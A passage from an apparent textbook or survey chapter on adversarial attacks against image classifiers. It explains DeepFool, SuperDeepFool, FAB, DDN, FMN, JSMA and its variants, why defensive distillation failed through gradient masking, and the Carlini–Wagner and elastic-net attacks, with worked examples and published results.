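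rᵢ = |f′_k| · w′_k / ‖w′_k‖₂².

Under the linear approximation, the region with label y is a polyhedron, and each DeepFool step moves to its nearest face. If the classifier is linear and the pixel limits do not interfere, a single step finds the minimum perturbation.

In the one-pixel example of the previous section, FGSM moved toward class B, which was more probable than class C but farther away. Under this rule, DeepFool compares the distances, 1/2 = 0.5 for B and 4/20 = 0.2 for C, and moves toward C.

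The rule requires extra computation because each iteration needs the gradient of every class's logit, while an FGSM step needs only the gradient of the loss. DeepFool repeats the comparison at every iteration, so the class it moves toward can change. It is an untargeted attack, but fixing k at a chosen class makes it targeted.

### Other norms and the link to FGSM

The same construction works for other ℓp norms. With 1/p + 1/q = 1 as before, DeepFool chooses the class with the smallest |f′_k| / ‖w′_k‖_q and takes the step

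rᵢ = (|f′_k| / ‖w′_k‖_q^q) · |w′_k|^(q−1) · sign(w′_k),

where the power, the sign and the last product apply to each pixel separately. For p = 2 this is the step above. For ℓ∞, q is 1, so the power of |w′_k| is 1 for every pixel with a non-zero gradient, and the step becomes

rᵢ = (|f′_k| / ‖w′_k‖₁) · sign(w′_k).

The ℓ∞ version of DeepFool takes a sign step like FGSM's, but computes the step's length. In the four-pixel example, the length is 2/8 = 0.25, which is the value of ε at which FGSM reaches the boundary. With two classes, the first ℓ∞ step of DeepFool is always an FGSM step with ε set to the estimated distance to the boundary, because the same signs raise the loss and lower the score.

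DeepFool and FGSM differ when there are more than two classes, because DeepFool uses the gradient for one rival class and FGSM uses a weighted average of the gradients for all rival classes. They also differ after the first step, because the gradient of a deep network can change sign for some pixels between iterations. Later steps then partly reverse the earlier change to those pixels, leaving them closer to their original values than the rest.

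### The 2015 measurements

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on two networks for MNIST, two for CIFAR-10 and two pre-trained ImageNet networks (CaffeNet and GoogLeNet). For each image, they divided the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation by the ℓ2 norm of the image, then averaged this ratio over the test set (the validation set for ImageNet). They compared DeepFool with FGSM and with the penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues, which was too slow for the ImageNet networks.

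| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | Penalty method | Time per image, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 110 ms, 20 ms, over 4 s |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 50 ms, 10 ms, over 2 s |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 | 1,100 ms, 180 ms, over 50 s |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.039 | 220 ms, 50 ms, over 7 s |
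| CaffeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0027 | 0.035 | – | 510 ms, 50 ms, – |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0019 | 0.047 | – | 800 ms, 80 ms, – |

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. Its perturbations were slightly smaller than those of the penalty method, which took at least thirty times as long. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 times were measured on a laptop and the ImageNet times on a graphics card. On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's average perturbation was about one five-hundredth the size of the image, while FGSM's was 25 times as large as DeepFool's. On the MNIST LeNet, FGSM's perturbation was as large as the image.

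The comparison with FGSM overstates the difference in perturbation size, partly because of how ε was chosen. There was no general rule for setting ε, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the smallest value that made a network misclassify 90% of the images. Every image received this same ε, though most needed less, whereas DeepFool's figure is an average of the distances found for each image. Suppose the images of a two-class linear classifier lie at ℓ∞ distances from the boundary spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. The average distance is 0.05, but the ε that fools the classifier on 90% of them is 0.09. FGSM's perturbations would therefore be 1.8 times the average distance, even though its direction is exactly right for every image.

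The choice of norm added to the gap. An FGSM step has the largest possible ℓ2 size for its ℓ∞ size, because every pixel moves by the full ε. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeated the comparison on the four smaller networks with the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool and relative ℓ∞ sizes, the gap narrowed:

| Network | DeepFool | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Fully connected (MNIST) | 0.04 | 0.11 |
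| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| LeNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.015 | 0.028 |

FGSM's perturbations were now two to three times as large as DeepFool's, compared with 3.5 to 5 times in ℓ2. The 90% rule still inflates these figures by an unknown amount. But FGSM also has a real weakness: on some datasets it could not fool the network on every image, even with a very large ε.

### Why DeepFool's distance is an upper bound

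Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that their algorithm is greedy and not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, but they believe its results are good approximations.

DeepFool can miss the minimum because each step takes the shortest route from the current point, and the sum of these steps need not be the shortest route from the original image. In the two-pixel example, the closest boundary point is (0.266, 0.258), at a distance of 0.336. DeepFool's first step followed the gradient at the starting point, which favours changing x₂, and later steps did not undo this. Its final perturbation of 0.352 is about 5% larger than the minimum.

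Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, tested how far DeepFool's perturbations are from minimal on deep networks. A minimal ℓ2 perturbation ends on the decision boundary and is perpendicular to it there. If it met the boundary at a slant, sliding its end point along the boundary would shorten it.

DeepFool met neither condition reliably. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues could shrink its perturbations by up to about a tenth before the share of fooled images dropped sharply, so many of the perturbations went well past the decision boundary. DeepFool stops as soon as the label is wrong, even if its last step overshot the boundary. A line search back toward the original image reduced the median perturbation by 15% to 19% on four CIFAR-10 networks.

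The perturbation's direction was a bigger problem. The cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the perpendicular to the boundary should be 1. It was 0.89 on LeNet, a small network, but 0.14 on ResNet-18, an angle of about 82 degrees, so DeepFool's perturbations on ResNet-18 were almost parallel to the boundary where they met it. A line search cannot correct this because it changes only the perturbation's length.

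Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also proved that, for two classes, DeepFool's steps converge to the boundary if the boundary is close enough and the gradient changes slowly and stays away from zero. The theorem does not cover which boundary point the steps reach.

These errors matter most when DeepFool is used to test a defence. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) ran it on an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples. At an ℓ2 size of 1.5, they measured a robust accuracy of 93.1% with DeepFool alone and 67.3% when they kept the smallest perturbation from three attacks. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, at a size of 0.5, the figures were 38.3% and 0.1%, so testing with DeepFool alone would have greatly overstated that network's robustness.

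DeepFool did better on Inception v3, an ImageNet network, where its median perturbation was 0.27, smaller than the 0.32 of the new attack Rony and colleagues were proposing. Differences in software may explain some of this unevenness, since Cinà and colleagues found that different implementations of the same attack can give significantly different results.

### Pulling the search back toward the image

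*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduces FAB, an attack that keeps DeepFool's linear approximation. FAB projects both the current point and the original image onto the predicted boundary, then moves to a weighted average of the two projections. Including the original image's projection keeps drawing the search toward the original image. FAB also applies the limits on pixel values when it computes the projections, whereas DeepFool clips the values afterwards.

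When FAB finds an adversarial example, it moves a tenth of the way back to the original image and continues from there. Croce and Hein compared it with DeepFool and three other attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, at five ℓ2 limits each. Robust accuracy measured with DeepFool was on average 21 percentage points higher than with the best attack, and at most 91 points higher. Measured with FAB using 100 restarts, it was on average 0.1 points higher than with the best attack, and at most 1.6 points higher.

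SuperDeepFool makes a smaller change, adding one projection to DeepFool:

1. Run DeepFool from the current point until it finds a point x̃ with a wrong label.
2. Compute w, the gradient at x̃ of the gap between the new class's logit and the original one's.
3. Replace the perturbation x̃ − x₀, where x₀ is the original image, with its component along w: x = x₀ + ((x̃ − x₀)·w / ‖w‖₂²) · w.
4. If x still has the original label, return to the first step.

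The third step keeps only the component of the perturbation that is perpendicular to the boundary at x̃. This shorter perturbation may no longer reach the boundary, so DeepFool runs again from the new point.

In the two-pixel example, without the 2% stretch, DeepFool reaches the boundary with the perturbation (−0.179, −0.301), of size 0.350. Projecting this perturbation onto the gradient there, (1, 0.80), gives (−0.256, −0.204), which changes the first pixel more and the second less. The score is now 0.019, just short of the boundary, and DeepFool then reaches it with a total perturbation of size 0.340. A second round of projection and DeepFool reduces the size to 0.337, and the minimum is 0.336.

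Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried other combinations of the two operations on a small CIFAR-10 network. Alternating a single DeepFool step with a single projection reduced the median perturbation from 0.15 to 0.13, while running DeepFool to the boundary before each projection reduced it to 0.10. Three projections in a row did worse than one. They suspect that each projection shortens the perturbation but loses some of DeepFool's progress toward the boundary, so repeating it loses more.

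The correction can change conclusions about network design. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Adding max-pooling raised the median distance to the boundary from 0.40 to 0.90 when measured with DeepFool, but only from 0.16 to 0.21 when measured with SuperDeepFool. Most of the apparent gain in robustness was an increase in DeepFool's error.

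### Adjusting the size separately: DDN and FMN

Another group of methods gives up the idea of jumping to a predicted boundary. Rony and colleagues noted that finding the worst perturbation of a fixed size is easier than finding the smallest one that works, because a simple projection can enforce a limit on size but not a condition on the label. Their Decoupled Direction and Norm attack (DDN) therefore solves the easier problem while adjusting the size as it goes. It starts with a size of ε = 1, and each iteration does the following:

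1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, rescale it to a set length, and add it to the perturbation.
2. If the current image is adversarial, reduce ε by 5%. Otherwise increase it by 5%.
3. Rescale the perturbation to an ℓ2 size of exactly ε and clip the image to the valid range.

The attack returns the smallest successful perturbation it has found. Its name refers to the fact that the gradient determines only the direction and the label determines only the size. The 5% reduction is based on the format of image files, because a hundred reductions in a row take ε from 1 to about 0.006, small enough to find a change of one grey level in one pixel.

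Unlike DeepFool, DDN continues after its first success, going back and forth across the boundary while the gradient steps turn the perturbation toward a closer point. It also doesn't need to search for the penalty method's constant c. With 100 iterations, DDN attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs in under 10 minutes. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, a refined penalty method, took over 35 hours and found larger perturbations on average.

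DDN works only for ℓ2. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the approach to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ with an attack called FMN, which brings back DeepFool's distance estimate. Let L be the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. Until FMN finds its first adversarial example, it sets the permitted size to

ε = ‖δ‖_p + L / ‖∇L‖_q,

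the size of the perturbation so far plus the predicted remaining distance. In the four-pixel example, this gives the exact distance in the first iteration: 0.25 for ℓ∞, 0.426 for ℓ2 and 0.5 for ℓ1. DeepFool would use such an estimate to place the next point, but FMN uses it only as a limit. The perturbation itself moves by a separate gradient step that lowers L.

Once it has found an adversarial image, FMN, like DDN, shrinks ε when the current image is adversarial and enlarges it when it is not. But FMN changes ε by percentages that decline over the run so that the search converges. It also treats ε as a maximum, whereas DDN scales every perturbation to size ε. Pintor and colleagues explain that this constant scaling hinders the search in other norms, especially those that favour changing few pixels. For ℓ0, FMN enforces the limit by keeping only the largest changes and setting the others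 to zero.

Pintor and colleagues tested FMN on seven MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, where it often came within 10% of its final perturbation size after 10 to 30 queries. Its advantage over earlier attacks was largest in ℓ1. It did slightly worse than some other attacks on a few defended networks, which they attribute to noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared the methods under the ℓ2 norm on a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 and two ResNet-50 models for ImageNet, one trained normally and one trained on adversarial examples. Each cell gives the median perturbation, then the average number of gradient computations per image.

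| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, trained on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) |
| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.10 (1,000) |
| FMN | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (1,000) | 0.82 (1,000) |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) |

On the ordinary networks, DeepFool used roughly 60% as many gradient computations as SuperDeepFool, but its perturbations were about three times as large. SuperDeepFool did not always find the smallest perturbation. On a defended MNIST network, its median perturbation was 1.37 and FMN's was 1.34, although FMN used 1,000 iterations and failed on 11% of the digits. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues proved convergence results for the DeepFool step and the projection separately, but not for the two combined.

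A fast attack that always finds the true minimum is unlikely to exist. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proved that deciding whether a network of rectified linear units has an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves such problems efficiently in every case. On small networks, Marro and Lombardi could compute the exact minimum distance, and the best result from a pool of seven attacks exceeded it by only 2% to 5% on average.

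Computing the smallest adversarial perturbation exactly is too slow for large networks, so DeepFool's error on them is unknown. As a reference value, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use the smallest perturbation that any attack in a large pool finds for each image. This is an upper bound on the true distance, and adding attacks or queries can only bring it closer.

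## The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA)

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes as few pixels as it can and pushes each of them all the way to black or white. FGSM, by contrast, changes every pixel slightly, and DeepFool usually changes all of them too. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues designed JSMA in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) as a targeted attack with a small ℓ0 size, which is the number of input features changed. They expected small ℓ0 sizes to matter most for inputs such as malware files, which are harder to alter freely than images.

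The ℓ0 size counts the changed pixels, so it has no useful gradient. JSMA therefore uses a greedy search that ranks the pixels by how much changing them would help the attack, changes the highest-ranked ones, and ranks the rest again.

### The saliency score

The ranking comes from the *Jacobian*, a table of the input gradients of all the class logits, with one row per class and one column per pixel. The entry in row k and column i, ∂Z_k/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the logit of class k changes as pixel i gets brighter. For MNIST the table has 10 × 784 = 7,840 entries. Like DeepFool, JSMA uses the rows separately. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) shows that both attacks can be written as rules for turning a Jacobian into a ranking or a step.

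For a target class t, JSMA reduces each column to two numbers:

aᵢ = ∂Z_t/∂xᵢ, the effect of pixel i on the target's logit, and

bᵢ = Σ ∂Z_k/∂xᵢ over all classes k other than t, its effect on the sum of the other logits.

The *saliency score* for brightening pixel i is

Sᵢ = aᵢ · |bᵢ| if aᵢ > 0 and bᵢ < 0, and 0 otherwise.

A pixel scores above zero only if brightening it raises the target class's logit and lowers the sum of the other logits. Raising the target's logit is not enough, because another logit might rise faster and stay ahead. To darken pixels, JSMA uses the same formula with both sign conditions reversed.

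Multiplying the two effects favours pixels that both raise the target's logit and lower the sum of the others. A pixel with a = 5 and b = −5 scores 25, while one with a = 9 and b = −1 scores 9, although both widen the gap between the target's logit and that sum by 10. The score is a rule of thumb, because the label depends on the gap between the target's logit and the highest other logit, which the score does not measure.

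Sheatsley and colleagues point out that computing a full Jacobian takes time proportional to the number of pixels times the number of classes. With a single target, two backward passes would be enough, one for the target logit and one for the sum of the other logits, whose derivative is bᵢ.

### Why pairs, and why logits

Few pixels meet both conditions, so JSMA scores pixels in pairs. It adds the two pixels' a values, adds their b values, and applies the same formula to the sums. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and fails because it slightly raises the other classes. Another has a = −0.5 and b = −6, and fails because it slightly lowers the target. Together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, which meets both conditions and gives a score of 26.6. Larger groups would be more flexible, but the number of combinations grows too fast.

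The conditions are hard to meet because the attack uses logits. Softmax probabilities always add up to 1, so if the attack used them instead, bᵢ would equal −aᵢ for every pixel, the two conditions would become one, and the score would be aᵢ². Papernot and colleagues chose logits because the softmax produces extreme derivatives, which made the saliency maps less accurate.

### The algorithm

The inputs are an image, a target class t, a step θ (+1 to brighten pixels, −1 to darken them) and a cap on the share of pixels that may change. JSMA then repeats these steps:

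1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels still in the search set, which at first contains all of them.
3. Add θ to both pixels of the best pair, clipping them to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Remove pixels that have reached 0 or 1 from the search set.

JSMA stops when the classifier assigns the target label t, when it reaches the cap on changed pixels, or when no usable pair of pixels is left. With θ = ±1, it sets each chosen pixel to its maximum or minimum value and removes it from the search set, so it never changes that pixel again. Smaller steps made JSMA change more pixels in total.

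### The four-pixel example

The four-pixel classifier has the score f = Z₁ − Z₂ with weights (4, −2, 1, 1), and f = 2 at the image (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5). JSMA also needs the individual logits, so let Z₁ = f/2 and Z₂ = −f/2. With class 2 as the target, a = (−2, 1, −0.5, −0.5) and b = (2, −1, 0.5, 0.5).

In the form that darkens single pixels, the saliency scores are 4, 0, 0.25 and 0.25. JSMA picks the first pixel and lowers it from 0.6 to 0. The classifier's score becomes 2 − 4 × 0.6 = −0.4 and the label changes. The ℓ0 size is 1, the smallest possible. A drop of 0.5 would have reached the boundary. The extra 0.1 does not change the ℓ0 size, but it makes the perturbation larger than necessary in the other three measures, where its size is 0.6.

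The pair form changes one more pixel than necessary because it has to change two. The best partner for the first pixel is the third or the fourth, which tie. Setting both pixels to 0 brings the score to −0.9, well past the boundary, with an ℓ0 size of 2.

Brightening fails because only the second pixel has a positive score, and raising it to 1 leaves f at 0.8. The pair form does worse because it must also brighten a pixel that hinders the attack, and it stops at f = 1.3. A user who chooses the wrong direction in advance can therefore miss an adversarial example that requires changing only one pixel.

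The result also depends on how the score is divided between the logits. If Z₁ were f and Z₂ were always 0, every label and probability would be the same, but a would be zero for every pixel and JSMA would not change any of them.

### The MNIST study

Papernot and colleagues tested JSMA on a version of LeNet that classified 99.41% of MNIST test digits correctly. They took 10,000 digits each from the training, validation and test data and tried to make the network misclassify each digit as each of the nine wrong classes, 270,000 attempts in total. The attack brightened pixels two at a time and could change at most 14.5% of the image, which allows 56 pairs, or 112 pixels.

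JSMA reached the target in 97.10% of attempts. The successful perturbations changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, about 32 of 784, and each took less than a second to compute. Raising the cap further hardly increased the success rate. In 9,000 attempts that darkened pixels instead, the success rate was 64.7% and the average change was 3.62%. The researchers suggest that removing ink takes away information the network needs to recognise any digit. A simpler factor is that most of a digit image is already black and cannot get darker.

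Digits were much harder to turn into a 1 or a 7 than into a 0, 8 or 9, as one would expect of an attack that can only add ink.

Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to test whether people could still read the altered digits. Participants identified 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly. They identified about 90% correctly when up to 14.29% of the pixels had changed (112 of 784), and 71% beyond that. So nearly all successful JSMA examples stay readable, but the study did not test whether people noticed the changes, and white specks on a black background are easy to see. Software can also detect the changes easily, because the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher in the altered images.

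In another experiment, the researchers ran JSMA on a completely black image, once for each target class. The results for 0, 2, 3 and 5 were recognisable as those digits, and the researchers took this as a sign that the saliency map finds the features that matter for a class. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with a stronger ℓ0 attack, and none of the digits were recognisable. The shapes in the JSMA images apparently came from pixels that the attack had changed unnecessarily.

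### The cost of searching pairs

JSMA scores every pair of pixels at each step. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels and therefore about 307,000 pairs, but a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values and about 11 billion pairs. Carlini and Wagner could not run JSMA on ImageNet because there were too many pairs to score. They reported that its success rate falls dramatically if it searches single pixels instead, and they recorded it as failing on every photograph.

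### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues tried to defend against JSMA by adding 18,000 JSMA examples to the training data, but this reduced the attack's success rate by only 7.2%. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) then proposed one of the first defences that seemed to work and tested it against JSMA. It appeared to stop the attack almost completely.

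Distillation was originally a way to compress a large network by training a small one on its output probabilities. Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size and a softmax with a *temperature* T, which divides every logit by T before taking exponentials. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The procedure is:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
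2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. An untidy 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
3. Train a second network on these probabilities instead of the labels, again at temperature T.
4. Use the second network with T set back to 1.

Papernot and colleagues expected this to help for two reasons. First, the probabilities contain information about which classes resemble each other, which should make the second network less likely to fit single examples too tightly. Second, for fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the derivatives of the probabilities smaller. They argued that training would build this lower sensitivity into the weights, where it would remain after T returned to 1, but said this needed further analysis.

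They attacked 100 images from each dataset, aiming each at all nine wrong classes and allowing at most 112 changed values.

| Training | JSMA success, MNIST | JSMA success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| T = 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Defensive distillation changed accuracy on unaltered images by less than 1.4 percentage points. At T = 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 without distillation. Papernot and colleagues interpreted the smaller gradients as evidence of a smoother model. They wrote that the defence "does not start an arms race", because it was unclear how an attacker could adapt to it. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*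 that the defence also resisted FGSM.

Two details in these results suggested another explanation. Distillation at T = 1, which trains on probabilities without changing the temperature, gave almost no protection, so the benefit came from the temperature. Also, 10⁻⁴⁰ is too small to represent at full precision in the 32-bit arithmetic the experiments used.

### How the defence failed

Carlini and Wagner (2016) published the explanation the same month, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. During training the softmax divides the logits by T, so the network learns to make them about T times larger. They found that the absolute logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. When T is set back to 1, these larger logits enter the softmax undivided and the gradients round to zero. Croce and Hein later found the same problem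 when they tested PGD.

The four-pixel classifier shows why this offers no protection. Multiplying its weights and b by 100 raises f from 2 to 200. The probability of class 2 falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero, and every softmax derivative becomes zero too. But the boundary has not moved, so darkening the first pixel by slightly more than 0.5 still changes the label. This is called *gradient masking*, where the gradients become uninformative but the adversarial examples still exist.

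The published tests had used a version of JSMA that takes derivatives of the softmax outputs, as its designers confirmed to Carlini and Wagner. On a distilled network this version has nothing to rank. The repair took three changes:

- Divide the logits by T before the softmax, which restores the gradients.
- Rank pixels by the difference a − b instead of the product.
- Search single pixels instead of pairs.

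Because the probabilities add up to 1, a − b equals 2a here, so the repaired attack picks the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest. This also means that the best pair is the two best single pixels, so the attack loses nothing by no longer choosing pixels in pairs.

The repaired attack reached its target on 96.4% of MNIST attempts against a network distilled at T = 100, changing 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time, changing 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner caution that the comparison is not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, but the results show no sign that distillation added robustness.

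In a longer study the same year, Carlini and Wagner supported this with stronger attacks they had built, one each for the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances. All three succeeded against distilled networks on every image they tried. On MNIST with a random target, the average ℓ2 perturbation was 2.2 for a distilled network and 1.76 for an ordinary one. The distillation temperature had no visible effect on this distance (correlation −0.05), although JSMA's success rate fell as the temperature rose, as its designers had reported.

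An attacker does not need the distilled network's gradients to fool it. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial examples on an ordinary network, requiring the target class's logit to exceed all others by a set margin. At a margin of 40, nearly all of them also fooled the distilled network. A margin of 20 was enough when the second network was also ordinary.

Dividing the logits by T did not make FGSM succeed on distilled networks, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. They also reported that the original JSMA fails on these networks even when it uses logits. They attributed this to JSMA treating all classes as equally important. If brightening a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and a very unlikely class's logit by 15, JSMA does not select the pixel, and they argued that larger logits magnify this flaw. In *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, however, Wiyatno and Xu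 (2018) found that at T = 100, logit versions of JSMA succeeded on 95.6% to 100% of images, while softmax versions succeeded on at most 5%.

The two teams' tests differed because Wiyatno and Xu counted only the easiest target for each image. Larger logits alone cannot explain a failure, because multiplying all logits by 100 multiplies every saliency score by 10,000 without changing their ranking.

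Papernot and McDaniel, who designed defensive distillation, acknowledged in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could now evade it, and named gradient masking as a cause. They proposed a variant that drops the high temperature and adds an extra class for suspicious inputs. On MNIST, the variant handled a large fraction of FGSM and JSMA examples whose perturbations had an ℓ2 size below 4, but a Carlini–Wagner attack could still evade it at some settings. They called their evaluation preliminary.

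### Better saliency scores

Maximal JSMA, a later version by Wiyatno and Xu, removes the need to choose a target class or decide whether to brighten or darken pixels. At each step it scores every pair of pixels for every class, both for brightening and for darkening, and makes the change with the highest score. It stops when the network assigns any wrong label. On an MNIST network it changed 14.1 pixels on average, compared with 17.9 for ordinary JSMA with the easiest of the nine targets. On CIFAR-10, ordinary JSMA did slightly better, changing 15.5 pixels compared with 19.1 for the maximal version.

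Wiyatno and Xu also measured how much changing pixels to the limit increases the perturbation's size in other norms. When they instead changed pixels in steps of 0.1 and by no more than 0.5, the average ℓ2 norm of Maximal JSMA's perturbations on MNIST fell from 3.04 to 1.71, while the number of changed pixels doubled from about 15 to 31.

Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, deal with the hopeless classes. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 for the current class, 0.49 for the target, 0.01 for a third class and 0 for the rest. Plain JSMA gives equal weight to lowering every class except the target, though only the current one stands in the way. Their weighted version multiplies each class's derivative by its probability:

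bᵢ = Σ p_k · ∂Z_k/∂xᵢ over all classes k other than t.

The weights come from the derivative of ln p_t, the logarithm of the target's probability, which contains exactly this sum.

Taylor JSMA, a further version, also multiplies both effects by how much the pixel can still change, which is 1 − xᵢ when brightening. Plain JSMA ignores this limit. On a linear classifier, a pixel with a weight of 4 that can change by only 0.1 can move the score by 0.4, while one with a weight of 2 that can change by 0.6 can move it by 1.2.

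Combey and colleagues compared the three versions on test images. They tried all nine wrong classes as targets, so the comparison includes both random and easy targets. The table gives the success rate, then the average number of changed values in successful attempts.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.34% (44.6) | 84.91% (46.1) |
| Weighted JSMA | 96.98% (38.1) | 94.99% (38.8) |
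| Taylor JSMA | 98.68% (35.5) | 96.96% (37.5) |

JSMA's 87% success rate on MNIST is lower than the 97% originally reported because the network was better trained. Combey and colleagues measured 96.7% on a less accurate network. Their new versions of JSMA also ran faster because they needed fewer steps, although each step still searches over pairs of pixels.

### Sparse attacks without saliency maps

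JSMA starts with no changed pixels and adds to them, whereas Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack starts with all pixels free to change and freezes them one by one. Each round runs their ℓ2 attack on the pixels that are still free. It then multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient there to estimate how much that change contributed, and freezes the pixel that contributed least. The process ends when the ℓ2 attack fails. For random targets on MNIST, the ℓ0 attack changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 56 for JSMA with logits, and it also worked on ImageNet. But it is slow. Combey and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to make nine adversarial examples from one CIFAR-10 image with it, compared with 100 seconds for their own attacks.

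*SparseFool* (2018) gets its speed from DeepFool, which it runs to find a nearby point on the boundary. It then treats the boundary there as flat and crosses it with the ℓ1 solution, which changes the pixel with the largest absolute weight first and moves to the next only if that pixel reaches black or white. If the real boundary curves away and the label stays the same, SparseFool repeats the process from the new point. In the four-pixel example, it changes only the first pixel, by just over 0.5, while JSMA changes that pixel by 0.6.

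SparseFool does not need to search over pairs of pixels. In MNIST tests reported in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), JSMA changed 2.9 times as many pixels as SparseFool and took 4.7 times as long. JSMA became much slower on larger images, while SparseFool took an average of 7 seconds for an ImageNet photograph and changed 0.21% of its pixels. Changing the same number of randomly chosen values fooled the networks far less often, so the choice of pixels matters as well as their number.

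*σ-zero* (2024) returns to the original obstacle, that a count of pixels has no useful gradient, and replaces the count with a smooth function:

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), summed over all coordinates, with a small positive σ.

An unchanged pixel adds 0 to this sum and a strongly changed one adds almost 1. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 adds 0.996, a change of 0.1 adds 0.91 and a change of 0.01 adds 0.09. As σ shrinks toward 0, the sum approaches the number of changed pixels.

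The attack uses ordinary gradient descent to minimise this sum together with a loss that is positive while the label is correct. Once the label is wrong, the descent works to reduce the count, and if the label becomes correct again, it returns to reducing the loss. After each step, the attack sets changes below a threshold to exactly zero. It raises the threshold while the image is adversarial and lowers it otherwise.

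With σ = 0.001, the smooth count is steepest for pixel changes of about 0.02 and nearly flat at 0.5, so the descent shrinks small changes toward zero and leaves large ones in place. An ℓ1 penalty pushes every change toward zero with the same strength, regardless of its size.

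## Elastic-net attacks (EAD)

Elastic-net attacks (EAD) penalise both the ℓ1 and the ℓ2 size of a perturbation. They usually change fewer pixels than DeepFool but, unlike JSMA, do not push each chosen pixel to black or white. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) built EAD by adding an ℓ1 penalty to Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, which was then the strongest attack in that norm.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

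The Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack is a penalty method, like the one Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013. For a target class t it solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · L(x + δ) subject to x + δ in [0,1]^d,

where L is a *logit-margin loss*:

L(x′) = max(highest other logit − Z_t(x′), −κ).

The loss is positive when another class has a higher logit than the target and zero when the target's logit equals the highest other logit. The constant c now multiplies the loss instead of the perturbation size, so a larger c puts more weight on changing the label. For an untargeted attack, L is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, with the same lower limit of −κ. In the four-pixel example, this is max(f, −κ).

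The *confidence parameter* κ sets how far past the boundary the attack goes. With κ = 0, the loss stops falling at the boundary, so moving further would only enlarge the perturbation. With κ = 20, the loss keeps falling until the target's logit leads all others by 20. These high-confidence examples have larger perturbations but transfer better, as in Carlini and Wagner's test on distilled networks.

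Carlini and Wagner chose the logit margin after testing seven losses on MNIST. For random targets, cross-entropy also succeeded every time, but its perturbations were about 25% larger in ℓ2. Three losses based on softmax probabilities succeeded in only 44% to 55% of attempts. Along the line from an image to its adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, while its probability stays near zero and then climbs steeply. A probability-based loss therefore needs a huge c at the start of the search, and that c is far too large once the probability begins to climb. The slope of a logit margin changes much less, so one value of c can work throughout the search.

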